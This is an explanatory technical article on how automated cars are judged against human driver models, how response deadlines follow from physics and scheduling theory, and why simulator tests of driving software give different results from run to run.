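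The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit human data on two kinds of conflict. In the first, the car ahead braked, and the model's response times rose with the gap much as people's do. Data on the second came from a University of Leeds simulator experiment, reported by Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) in *Looking for an out*, in which an oncoming car steered into the participant's lane. Each of the three versions had 21 or 22 participants. When the car cut across steeply, most people escaped towards the opposite lane, and when it came only partly into their lane, they typically passed on the shoulder side. In the middle version, it headed straight for them and most collided. The model reproduced all three patterns, colliding in 82.3% of its runs of the middle version. Its typical response times fell within the human range of about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds, but when the car came only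 partly into the lane, the model usually steered at least half a second later than people did.

A better test of the model came from a Canadian simulator experiment that the researchers had not used to adjust it. A car turned right at a red light into the participant's path, either from a standstill or without stopping. Twenty-six people faced each version. With its settings unchanged, the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. Like them, the model avoided most collisions when the car started from a standstill and often collided when the car had not stopped. Its response times varied less than theirs, probably because it represents one driver rather than 26.

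Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model to test which ones mattered. Without the accumulation of surprise, the model responded much sooner and avoided every collision with the car that turned without stopping. But it collided in most runs of the shallow version of the Leeds experiment, because it braked to a halt before it was clear which way to steer and, once stopped, could not move sideways. A robotic driver that acts on its first 100 ms of evidence could make the same mistake, so a fast response is useful only if the planner can still revise its decision. Removing the search for information made almost no difference in these conflicts, so the conflicts offer little support for that part of the theory.

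When the researchers had the model evaluate ten times as many plans, its collision rate in the middle version fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. A robotic driver could therefore match the Reference Driver and still fail to prevent many avoidable collisions. The published model is also not ready for the case of the pedestrian between the vans. It handles one other vehicle that doesn't react to it, and the researchers say it needs a better account of how people perceive something moving across their path.

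### Surprise as a measure of predictability

The same idea can be turned round to ask how surprising a car's own behaviour is to others. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) used a neural network that had learned from real traffic to predict where vehicles will be. It gives a probability for each possible position, and the simplest measure of surprise is

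surprise = −log P(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the network had given to what then happened. With logarithms to base 2, an outcome with a probability of one half scores 1, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 10.

This formula works less well for continuous quantities such as position, because the score no longer has a natural zero. The researchers therefore proposed two other measures. Residual Information compares the actual outcome with the one the network rated most likely, and the Reference Driver uses it to calculate surprise. Antithesis rises only when a previously unlikely outcome becomes more likely. The researchers tried both measures on two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that braked abruptly during a right turn.

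This could quantify behavioural predictability, which the surveys did not measure. Engineers could score each of a robotic driver's movements and look for peaks, such as when it brakes for no visible reason. However, two events are only a demonstration, and the network's expectations are a proxy for people's.

### The driver model in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The original 2021 text, reproduced by Lexploria, requires such a system to do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" in some situations. An annex defines this driver with a simple model that uses fixed delays. If the model driver could have avoided a collision, the system must avoid it too.

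When another car moves over, the driver in the model perceives a risk once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, so braking begins after 1.15 seconds. It reaches its full strength of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², 0.6 seconds later, at 1.75 seconds.

| | NIEON | Reference Driver | Original UN model |
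|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the response | first surprising evidence | surprise accumulates continuously | other car 0.375 m from the middle of its lane |
| Time until braking | 0.63 s or more in rear-end conflicts | varies with the situation and the run | 1.15 s |
| Can it steer away? | yes | yes | no |
| Same result every time? | yes | no | yes |

With these delays on the city street, a car at 50 km/h would hit the pedestrian at about 39 km/h, whereas NIEON would stop in time if she appeared all at once. The regulation doesn't apply its model to that situation, but the comparison shows how much the choice of benchmark matters, because a robotic driver can match that model and still be much slower than an alert person.

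*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, criticises driver models that either do nothing or brake fully. Careful drivers often ease off the accelerator earlier, when a car beside them first looks as if it might move into their lane. The regulation has since gained a second model, which can brake gently before a situation becomes critical.

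### A company's own yardstick

Waymo built NIEON, chooses how strict to make it, selects the scenarios and runs the tests in its own simulator. All the researchers who worked on the study of fatal collisions were employed by Waymo, as were four of the seven who worked on the Reference Driver. After one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo publicly cited a model of an attentive human. The company could favour itself without falsifying anything, for example by modelling a human who responds slightly more slowly.

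Peer reviewers could judge the Reference Driver's method and its fit to human data, but their review does not establish which version Waymo uses internally or how high a standard the company sets.

When Waymo announced the Reference Driver in June 2026, it offered the research code under a licence for non-commercial use, including benchmarking in academic publications. Other researchers can therefore rerun the model, change its settings and look for situations in which it drives implausibly badly. They can't repeat the comparison with Waymo's system without access to that system.

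The university co-authors bring expertise and some independence, though they are partners in the project. The Canadian experiment is stronger evidence that the Reference Driver behaves like a person, because another group collected the human data and the model predicted them without further adjustment. The experiment does not settle whether a robotic driver should have to do better than a person.

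An official benchmark is public and the same for every manufacturer, so outsiders can examine it. It is not necessarily more accurate, as the fixed delays in Regulation No. 157 show. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines how competent and careful the official models are. Even this team had a link to Waymo's work, since Markkula also co-authored the Leeds experiment with two Waymo researchers.

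International rules may let manufacturers choose how to define a competent and careful driver. A proposed change to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* of UNECE, the UN body that oversees vehicle regulations, would have manufacturers explain how they determine this, without presuming that any one approach is better. A regulator that accepted a company's model could still limit the conflict of interest by fixing the model's response time and the test scenarios before the company tested its own system on them.

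## How theory sets the time limit for a driving decision

The time a robotic driver has to respond depends on speed, distance and brakes, so even one that reacts as fast as a careful human may respond too late. Researchers use physics to calculate the longest delay that still avoids a collision, and they analyse the software to calculate the longest delay it can cause. The car responds in time if the software's longest delay is shorter than the longest safe delay.

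### The safe gap behind another car

The stopping distance for the pedestrian assumes a stationary obstacle. A car ahead keeps moving while it brakes, so the car behind can follow more closely. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, calculates the minimum safe following distance. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care.

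In the worst case that RSS allows for, the car ahead brakes hard without warning. The car behind needs a moment to respond and happens to be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes less hard than the car ahead until both have stopped. To avoid a collision, the gap at the start must be at least

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

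- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear and front cars at the start
- ρ (rho): the rear car's response time
- a: the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time
- b_min: the least braking that the rear car then applies
- b_max: the hardest braking that the front car may apply

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Comparing where the two cars stop is enough, because the front car brakes harder. After the moment their speeds are equal, the rear car is faster, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

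Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s².

| Response time ρ | Rear car before braking | Rear car while braking | Front car while braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.0 m | 51.0 m | 25 m | 28 m |
| 0.5 s | 10.3 m | 55.1 m | 25 m | 40 m |
| 1 s | 21.0 m | 60.5 m | 25 m | 57 m |

Even a car that responded instantly would need a gap of 25 metres, because in the formula it brakes only half as hard as the car ahead. Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 3 metres. The car travels 2 metres in that time at a steady speed, and the rest is needed because it may be accelerating, which lengthens its braking distance.

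RSS turns this distance into a rule for driving. When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car may do anything for the next ρ seconds except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and once stopped it must not set off while the gap is too short. A car that follows this rule can't hit the one ahead before the gap is safe again. Any later shortfall starts from a safe gap, so the same argument applies and the proof covers a drive of any length. Other researchers have since checked a proof of RSS by machine.

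### Buying time with distance or speed

The same formula gives the longest response time that a given gap allows. With a gap of 40 metres and the values above, the rear car has 0.49 seconds to respond if both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 1.08 seconds at 15 m/s and 1.89 seconds at 10 m/s. The deadline for a driving decision therefore depends on speed and distance, and a car with a slow computer can be as safe as one with a fast computer if it keeps further back or drives more slowly.

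The highest-scoring model in the road tests by Huang and colleagues, a large learned model, took 1.5 seconds from image to plan. By the RSS formula, a car with that response time would need to stay 32 metres behind another car at 10 m/s, which is feasible in town, but 73 metres behind at 20 m/s. Other drivers would probably move into a gap that long. A car also can't choose how far ahead a pedestrian steps out, so it can gain time only by slowing down beforehand.

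Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, automated this trade-off between response time and gap in a research car that can hand its trajectory planning to a server over a 5G network. In simulation, 99% of responses took at most 0.319 seconds with the car's own planner and 0.450 seconds with the server. With the example values above, these times require gaps of 34.7 and 38.8 metres at 20 m/s. The car uses the server while the gap is long enough for the slower response. Below 38.8 metres, it starts its own planner at a reduced rate so that the planner can take over within about 0.05 seconds. Below 36.4 metres, the car switches to its own planner and brakes.

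The RSS proof holds only if ρ is a true maximum, but a response slower than the 99th percentile would come about once every ten seconds. Dehler and colleagues consider this acceptable because the next response, a tenth of a second later, is very likely to be on time. That is reasonable if slow responses are isolated, but a computer that is slow because the street is crowded may be slow many times in a row.

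A deadline can also be a direct function of speed. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving*, fix the distance λ that a vehicle may cover between sensing and acting. If it might accelerate by a in the meantime, its deadline at speed v is

d(v) = (√(v² + 2·λ·a) − v) / a

With λ = 20 metres and a = 2.5 m/s², the deadline is 1.66 seconds at 10 m/s and 0.94 seconds at 20 m/s. Yi and colleagues use the spare time at low speed to run the processor more slowly and save energy. *HetSched* (2022) instead derives a maximum safe speed from how much critical work the computer can finish on time. In *SEO* (2023), the car looks up the deadline in a table as it drives, using the distance and angle to an obstacle.

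A faster answer may be less accurate, so it is not always safer. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) compared two object detectors on a real car, using a replica of a pedestrian. At 7 m/s, the car needed 7.66 metres to stop with the fast detector and 11.14 metres with the accurate one, so it could stop for a pedestrian 10 metres ahead only with the fast one. At 17 m/s, the car needed 43.43 metres to stop with the fast detector, but that detector could not recognise the pedestrian until she was 40 metres away. The accurate detector recognised her at 72 metres, and the same figures imply that the car would need about 52 metres to stop.

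Simulations showed a conflict between reacting quickly and recognising hazards reliably. When a person stepped out from behind a truck, a car at 12 m/s avoided a collision with a deadline of 200 ms. It collided with longer deadlines, and also with one of 125 ms, because the detector fast enough for 125 ms recognised the person too late. In a traffic jam at 10 m/s, longer deadlines worked better because they left time for a detector that recognised a partly hidden motorcycle. Over 50 km of deliberately difficult driving, software that adjusted its deadline to the situation had 25 collisions, compared with 34 for the best fixed deadline. That difference could be chance, but no fixed deadline suited both the truck and traffic jam scenarios.

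### Checking that every task fits

Once engineers know the deadline, they have to check that the computer can meet it. Classical real-time analysis starts from a list of tasks. Each task runs once every period T and has a worst-case execution time C. In the simplest version, each run has to finish before the task's next period begins.

C divided by T is the share of the processor that the task uses. Suppose that one processor always works on the task with the nearest deadline and can interrupt any other task to do so. Every task will then finish on time as long as

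C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ 1

This is a schedulability test, which Liu and Layland published in 1973. A processor given more than one second of work per second must eventually fall behind, and they showed that this scheduling rule meets every deadline whenever the total is at most 1.

*Physics-Informed Mixed-Criticality Scheduling for F1Tenth Cars with Preemptable ROS 2 Executors* (Wilson, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2025) applies such an analysis to a model racing car. One task drives the car, one checks that the system is working, and two dummy tasks stand in for other work. The table shows the tasks in a normal mode and a faster mode.

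| Task | Longest run C | Normal period T | Share | Fast-mode period T | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 15 ms | 100 ms | 0.150 | 25 ms | 0.600 |
| Health check | 1 ms | 25 ms | 0.040 | 25 ms | 0.040 |
| First dummy task | 21 ms | 40 ms | 0.525 | 80 ms | 0.263 |
| Second dummy task | 8 ms | 30 ms | 0.267 | not running | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.982 | | 0.903 |

In normal mode the tasks barely fit. If the driving task ran every 25 ms and nothing else changed, the total would rise to 1.432 and the tasks would miss deadlines. To make room, the researchers stopped one dummy task and halved the frequency of the other.

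Even if the driving task passes the test, the car may take longer than one period to react. In normal mode, the task always finishes within 94 ms of becoming ready to run, but the car may take 170 ms to react to an obstacle. If the obstacle appears just after the task has read the sensor, the car can't respond until the task has run again. In the faster mode, the two figures are 16 and 41 ms.

Delays add up when tasks pass data along a chain. Yi and colleagues approximate the worst-case delay of a chain as twice the sum of its tasks' periods, since each task may wait one period for its turn and take another to finish. For example, if perception and planning each run every 100 ms and control runs every 30 ms, the chain can take 460 ms even though every task meets its deadline.

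### Where real driving software breaks the assumptions

Yano and Azumi compare this classical analysis with Autoware, the open-source robotic driver. The classical model assigns each deadline to a single task, which the scheduler can start and stop. Autoware's scheduler handles small pieces of program, but the deadlines that matter for safety apply to whole chains of these pieces. The chains also branch and merge, so there is no obvious single unit to analyse.

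Chains are particularly hard to analyze where they merge. In *Modeling and Scheduling of Fusion Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sobhani and Kim (2025) found three kinds of merging task in Autoware. Some run on a timer, some wait for new data from every source, and others run whenever any source delivers new data. Suppose a task merges a camera's 20 images a second with a lidar's 10 sweeps a second. If it waits for both, it runs about 10 times a second, but if it responds to either, it runs about 30 times. An analysis that confused these two kinds would misjudge the task's processor time by a factor of three.

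Sobhani and Kim can calculate an optimal timetable for all three kinds together, minimising either the longest reaction time or the age difference between the oldest and newest sensor readings used for a command. The age difference matters because a camera image and a lidar sweep taken at different moments may show the pedestrian in two places. However, their method models identical processor cores and needs a worst-case execution time for every task.

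Driving software also depends on hardware that the classical test leaves out. The software's neural networks run on graphics processors, which several programs may share, and all the programs compete for memory. A task can therefore have enough time on the main processor and still finish late because it had to wait for the graphics processor. Yano and Azumi list modelling these shared resources as an unsolved problem. The message-passing software may also run background work that the analysis doesn't include.

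Running times also vary with the scene. In data from a car running Baidu's Apollo software, Gog and colleagues found that the 99th-percentile response time of perception was 3.3 times the mean, partly because the time depended on how many traffic lights were in view. A faster car has less time to decide, yet it has to predict further ahead, which takes some prediction networks proportionally longer.

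Engineers could replace the fixed worst-case bound with a probabilistic one, which the running time exceeds with only a small, known probability. At ten decisions a second, a task would exceed a one-in-a-million bound about once every 28 hours of driving. Yano and Azumi suggest treating the two causes of variation separately. The number of objects explains much of the running time, so a model should include it directly and use probabilities only for the remaining variation. A car with such a model could predict that its decisions would take longer at a crowded crossing and slow down before reaching it.

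### Why some missed deadlines matter more

A complex robotic driver will occasionally miss a deadline, so it's useful to know when lateness is dangerous. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that "not all deadline misses are created equal". A late command may do little harm while a car is travelling steadily but a great deal during a sharp manoeuvre. The researchers propose measuring how far lateness makes the car stray from the path it would have taken with perfect timing.

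For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s might receive a new steering command every 100 ms and keep the previous one whenever a command is late. On a straight road, ten late commands in a row may make hardly any difference. But if the car is entering a bend with a radius of 50 metres and its wheels are still straight, one late command puts it about 1 centimetre off course. Ten in a row put it about 1 metre off, because the error grows with the square of the distance travelled, and that may be enough to take it out of its lane.

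The share of late commands is a poor measure of safety, because ten late commands in succession would do much more harm than ten spread over a minute. Engineers can instead set a "weakly hard" limit, which requires a task to meet at least m of every k consecutive deadlines, or forbids more than a certain number of misses in a row. Xu and colleagues calculate how far a system can stray under such a limit and construct schedules that keep it within a chosen distance.

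The calculation doesn't determine what that distance should be. Half a metre is harmless on an empty road but too much beside a cyclist. Xu and colleagues therefore include the surroundings in the model and point out that the same delay can be safe in one place and unsafe in another. A weakly hard limit also may not protect the pedestrian between the vans. If the car can miss one deadline in four, it may miss the one that matters when she steps out, and a single miss can use up most of the time left for braking.

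### A schedule that follows the road

Wilson and colleagues, some of whom also worked with Xu, applied this idea to the scheduler. They started from mixed-criticality scheduling, in which tasks of different importance share a computer. Such a system normally plans with optimistic running times. If an important task overruns, the scheduler delays or drops less important tasks so that the important one can finish. In Wilson and colleagues' version, the scheduler also gives the driving task more time when driving conditions require a quicker reaction, even if no task has overrun.

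In one paper's introductory example, a car on a racetrack can safely take 60 ms to react on a straight but only 40 ms on a bend. A conventional design would require it to react within 40 ms everywhere. The paper's design allows 60 ms on the straight, which leaves the computer time for other work, and switches to 40 ms for the bend.

To find the limits for their model car, the researchers combined models of its tasks, scheduler, steering program, physical motion and track. They calculated the longest reaction time that the schedule could produce, then simulated the car with that delay and looked for crashes. The steering program needed to react within 45 ms to get round the track safely, and the faster mode in the table achieves 41 ms. The car requests this mode when its predicted path comes within half a metre of an obstacle or the edge of the track. The switch must wait until the processor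 is idle, so the simulation includes that wait.

The result is a probability of crashing rather than a list of met deadlines. For a 20-second run, long enough for two laps, the estimated probability was between 0.2% and 3.4% with mode switching and between 48% and 68% without it. The researchers then drove the real model car through a narrowing track 20 times in each condition. With switching, it finished 17 runs and made an emergency stop in the other three. Without switching, it finished 13 runs, made an emergency stop in three and crashed in four.

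The track test alone is weak evidence, because even if switching made no difference, all four crashes would happen in the runs without it about once in 19 such experiments. The simulation is much clearer evidence, and it explains the crashes, since the car weaved from side to side when it reacted slowly.

A full-size robotic driver would be much harder to analyze than the model car, which used one processor core and one sensor on a track the researchers knew in advance. Even in this simple setup, the neural network occasionally took longer than its supposed maximum of 15 ms, and some reactions were slower than the calculated worst case. The scheduler dropped or slowed only dummy tasks. On a city street, the less important tasks might include tracking distant vehicles, and dropping that work could create a new danger.

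### What the formulas take for granted

All these calculations assume the car knows what is around it. If the sensors put the speed of the car ahead at 20 m/s when it is really 18, the RSS gap would be almost 5 metres too short with the earlier braking values. An object that perception misses triggers no response, however fast the computer is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately, by requiring at least two independent systems that can each detect any object.

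Friction affects how hard each car can brake, and a car can hardly measure the grip before braking. Suppose ice limits the braking of both the rear car and the car ahead to 2 m/s². At 20 m/s with a response time of half a second, the rear car needs a gap of only about 20 metres, because the car ahead also slides a long way. But if the car ahead is on a dry stretch and can brake at 8 m/s², the gap has to be about 95 metres. RSS allows different values for wet or icy roads, but someone has to choose them, and the car has to detect which ones apply.

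Other drivers may also behave in ways the model rules out. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 5 metres less, and the proof no longer holds. Drivers can also close a gap very quickly. In eight road tests by Dehler and colleagues, the gap became too short for the server's response time 17 times, and in four of those cases it was immediately too short for the car's own planner too. A car surrounded by traffic may be unable to avoid a collision, so RSS is designed only to ensure that the car never causes one.

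A designer could raise b_max to allow for harder braking by vehicles ahead, but at the extreme the car would have to treat them all as if they were standing still. With a response time of half a second, the required gap at 20 m/s would then grow from 40 to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to set reasonable values instead.

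## Repeated-run tests of whether the same situation gives the same behaviour

Researchers can test directly whether a car would make the same driving decision again by running one scenario many times and comparing the runs. This can't be established from timing theory, which only limits how late a decision can come. Researchers mostly run these tests in simulators, because they can't return every car, pedestrian and shadow on a real street to the same position.

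### A junction simulated a thousand times

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, tested CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on software made for video games. They ran each of six T-junction scenarios 1,000 times. The simulation had no robotic driver. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed lists of points 10 cm apart, so their paths should have been the same in every run.

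The researchers logged every road user's position every 0.1 seconds. For each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of each position across the runs, which measures how far the runs typically lie from their average. They used the largest value for any road user at any moment, because an average would have hidden rare deviations. They set a limit of 1 cm, which is small enough to distinguish a collision from a near miss.

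| Scenario | Largest deviation, all runs | Largest deviation before any collision, computer at most 75% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Pedestrians only, with or without a collision | practically zero | practically zero |

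Deviations grew after collisions and when the computer was busy. The researchers ran other programs alongside the simulator to load the processors to as much as 95%, and above about 75% the deviation exceeded the limit even without a collision. After a collision involving a car, it exceeded the limit at every load. In one scenario, a car that had not been in the collision began to stray about five seconds later.

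### Passing on one run and failing on the next

A deviation of a few centimetres matters if it changes the result of a test. Engineers call a test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on another although nothing has changed. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with a learned driving model called TransFuser++. In 40 of them (31.3%), the number of collisions or other violations differed between runs. This count includes more than the scenarios that pass on some runs and fail on others, because a scenario also qualifies if it has one collision on some runs and two on others.

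At one four-way junction, TransFuser++ met a red car and the encounter ended in four different ways. It got through safely in some runs and hit the red car in others. Sometimes neither car could move. In the worst case, TransFuser++ got stuck, then pushed on and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. The researchers suspect that slight differences in the vehicles' positions grew into these outcomes.

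In the scenario with the most varied results, a software fault let the car drive through a street barrier. The car did this in every run, but CARLA counted anywhere from zero to five collisions. Some of the 40 flaky scenarios may therefore reflect inconsistent collision counting rather than inconsistent driving.

In a follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the same team found that 96 of 220 CARLA scenarios (43.6%) were flaky. The team had switched to a newer version of CARLA and a different set of scenarios, so the increase doesn't show that CARLA became less reliable. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with its own driving model, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

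Other test set-ups also give very different figures. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) examined several combinations of simulator and driving software. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026), between 4% and 68% of those tests were flaky on one measure, depending on the combination, and up to 74% on another. The finding that a third of scenarios are flaky therefore applies to one simulator with one set of tests, not to robotic drivers in general.

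### Separating the simulator from the driving software

In their follow-up, Osikowicz and colleagues looked for the point at which two runs of the same scenario first differed. At each step the simulator sends sensor readings to the driving software, which returns a command. If the readings differ first, the variation began in the simulator. If the readings are identical but the commands differ, it began in the driving software.

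All 220 CARLA scenarios differed between runs, 217 of them within the first three sets of sensor readings. In MetaDrive, 71 of 1,500 scenarios differed, and the driving software varied first in only nine of those. The simulators therefore started most of the variation. But the CARLA runs are weak evidence of how repeatable the driving software was, because it hardly ever received identical readings after the first few steps.

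The researchers also report that the similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 seconds. That figure exaggerates the difference between the runs because it is the product of the similarity scores for all the readings and commands so far, about 480 in total. Even if each pair scored 99.5%, the product would be only 9%.

In Apollo, an open-source robotic driver from the Chinese company Baidu, variation can arise among the driving programs themselves. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 6,158 simulated scenarios, 658 of which ended in a collision, and ran each of those 658 nine more times. Only 471 of them (71.6%) ended in a collision in every rerun. In one scenario from their pilot work, Apollo sometimes turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit a car waiting at the lights, but in 16 of 20 runs it stopped well behind that car.

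The Apollo and Autoware planners are repeatable on their own. In the complete system, though, each planner uses whatever messages have reached it by the time it runs, and these vary from run to run.

In *Main Sources of Variability and Non-Determinism in AD Software*, Alcon, Brando and colleagues ruled out the simulator as a cause of variation by playing the same 35-second recording to the Apollo driving software 1,000 times. The program that finds obstacles in the lidar data processed between 512 and 535 messages per run. This variation must come from the driving software and its computer. The experiment measured timing rather than the car's path, so it doesn't show how often the car would have driven differently.

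### How identical runs drift apart

Thread scheduling is one cause. A program consists of one or more threads, and the operating system decides which thread runs on which processor core and when. If two threads are ready at once, the order in which they run may depend on what else the computer is doing. Chance and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the simulator priority over other programs. The deviations on a busy computer became much smaller but did not disappear, so scheduling probably causes a large part of them but may not cause them all.

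The order of messages can vary too. Autoware's programs communicate through ROS 2, a common software layer for robots, which typically runs a piece of code when a message for it arrives. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of a version of Autoware in which handling messages in the wrong order could be dangerous. If the car had to stop and then reverse, but the software handled the reverse command first, the car could try to reverse while still moving forwards at speed.

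Teper and colleagues measured the order of messages in a benchmark that imitates Autoware's structure. The benchmark's planner receives six streams of messages. For three of the 15 possible pairs of streams, the stream that nearly always came first in one run nearly always came second in another.

Rounding can also make a result depend on the order of the calculation. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. In a common format, adding 1 to 100 million gives exactly 100 million, because the 1 is too small to register. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among many cores, and the order in which it combines their results can change from run to run. As Chance and colleagues point out, rounding alone doesn't cause this variation, since the same calculation in the same order on the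 same hardware gives the same slightly wrong answer every time. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied options the system picks.

Missed time budgets have larger effects, because they can change which data the software uses. The code around the neural networks varies more in timing than the networks themselves, partly because of the number of objects in view and competition for memory. A trained network has fixed weights and consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which Alcon and colleagues describe as quite regular in time. In one of the replays, a single lidar message took unusually long to process, so the program started late on the next one. By the time it had finished that one, newer data had overwritten two messages it had never read.

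Some variation is deliberate. If a network rates an object as 55% likely to be a cyclist and 45% likely to be a pedestrian, the software can always choose "cyclist", as Apollo's does, or it can choose at random according to those percentages. Random choices let engineers explore what the network is unsure about, but the same image can then lead to different plans. Generative planners learn a range of plausible paths and draw one or more of them at random, and some vision-language-action models choose the words of their reasoning the same way.

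### Fixed seeds and logical time

Deliberate randomness is the easiest source of variation to control. A program usually gets its random numbers from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called a seed. Fixing the seed takes almost no effort and makes the random choices repeatable in a test, but it doesn't control the order of threads or messages.

A fixed seed is also less useful on the road than in a simulator. The next random number depends on how many the program has already used, so it would draw different numbers if it met the same scene ten minutes later. A planner could instead always choose its top-rated path, but that risks the kind of deadlock Deng and He's rider described.

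Engineers can remove the variation in message order by using logical time, which means the program handles events in order of their time stamps rather than their arrival. Suppose a camera program and a lidar program both start at 100 ms, and the designers allow each 20 ms. Both results are stamped 120 ms, whether the programs took 5 ms or 15 ms, and the planner always reads the camera result first. Menard and colleagues made their brake assistant repeatable in a similar way.

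Rewriting a whole robotic driver like this by hand would take a lot of work. Teper and colleagues built a tool that automatically converts ROS 2 software, without changing the original code, to run under Lingua Franca, a language that coordinates programs by logical time. They ran their Autoware benchmark 20 times for a minute each, and after the conversion the planner's messages came in the same order every time.

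The converted software took longer on average to turn a lidar reading into a driving command. Its average was 101 ms in every run, while the ordinary software's ranged from 3 to 87 ms across runs. At 50 km/h, a car travels up to 1.4 metres further in the extra time. After startup, the slowest responses were about the same for both, at 102 ms.

The longer average comes from the timing of the lidar program and the planner, which each run every 100 ms. In the ordinary software, the gap between them depends on when each program started. Lingua Franca started them at the same logical moment, so the lidar data always arrived just after the planner had run and was not used until the next cycle. Designers can avoid most of this delay by choosing a different offset, and the system would still be deterministic.

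Making the delay more consistent can also make it longer, and this drawback is harder to avoid. In a smaller experiment by Teper and colleagues, two programs each took a random time of up to 10 ms before sending a result to a third. As the total time allowance along each route increased from 0 to 25 ms, the delay became almost constant, but its median rose from about 10 to 27 ms. As in the brake assistant, fast runs had to take as long as slow ones.

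The tool can't convert some software, such as systems in which several programs send messages on one channel or the set of programs changes during operation. The benchmark did about 0.2 ms of arithmetic at each step, so it didn't test how the method performs with real perception software. If a step takes longer than its allowance, Lingua Franca can detect that the message is late, but designers still have to decide what the car does next. Waiting for the message preserves the order but may delay the brakes. Going ahead without it is faster, but the result may vary from run to run.

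### How many runs are enough

If a scenario fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a streak only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the exact values, with the computing time for a scenario that takes five minutes.

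| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time on one computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 50 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.5 days |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 28 years |

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes 25 hours. This is a sensible way to find out whether a simulator gives inconsistent results, but ten consistent runs are weak evidence that a given scenario is reliable. In a preliminary test by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 cm. If three in 1,000 is the true rate, someone who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

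The rule also requires the runs to be independent. In the ordinary ROS 2 software, the gap between the two timers was set at start-up and then barely changed. A minute of driving contains 600 planning cycles, but they all test roughly the same gap, so an engineer has to restart the software to test another. Similarly, 300 clean runs on an idle computer are poor evidence of how the software behaves on a busy one.

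If a scenario is fully repeatable, one run is enough to test it, because every later run would be the same. But one run can't show that the scenario is repeatable, so engineers have to ensure this through the design of the software and simulator. The result also applies only to that exact scenario. If a car stops for a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, that doesn't show it would stop for one 24.9 metres ahead.

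### Does determinism make a car safer?

The argument for determinism is that a car should behave on the road as it did in testing. This argument has some merit, because if the software can never handle "reverse" before "stop", one dangerous fault is eliminated and engineers don't have to hope their tests happened to include that order.

But a repeatable system can still be unsafe. If one car hits the pedestrian between the vans in 1% of runs and another hits her in every run, the second car is deterministic but far more dangerous. Its fault is easier to find in testing, but if nobody tests that situation, every car with the same software will make the same mistake there.

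Exact repeatability also has little direct effect on the road, where sensors never receive the same input twice. Making similar decisions in similar situations matters more there, and a repeatable system may not do this. For example, software that always picks the higher-rated of two options can switch from braking to swerving when the rating for braking drops from 50.1% to 49.9%.

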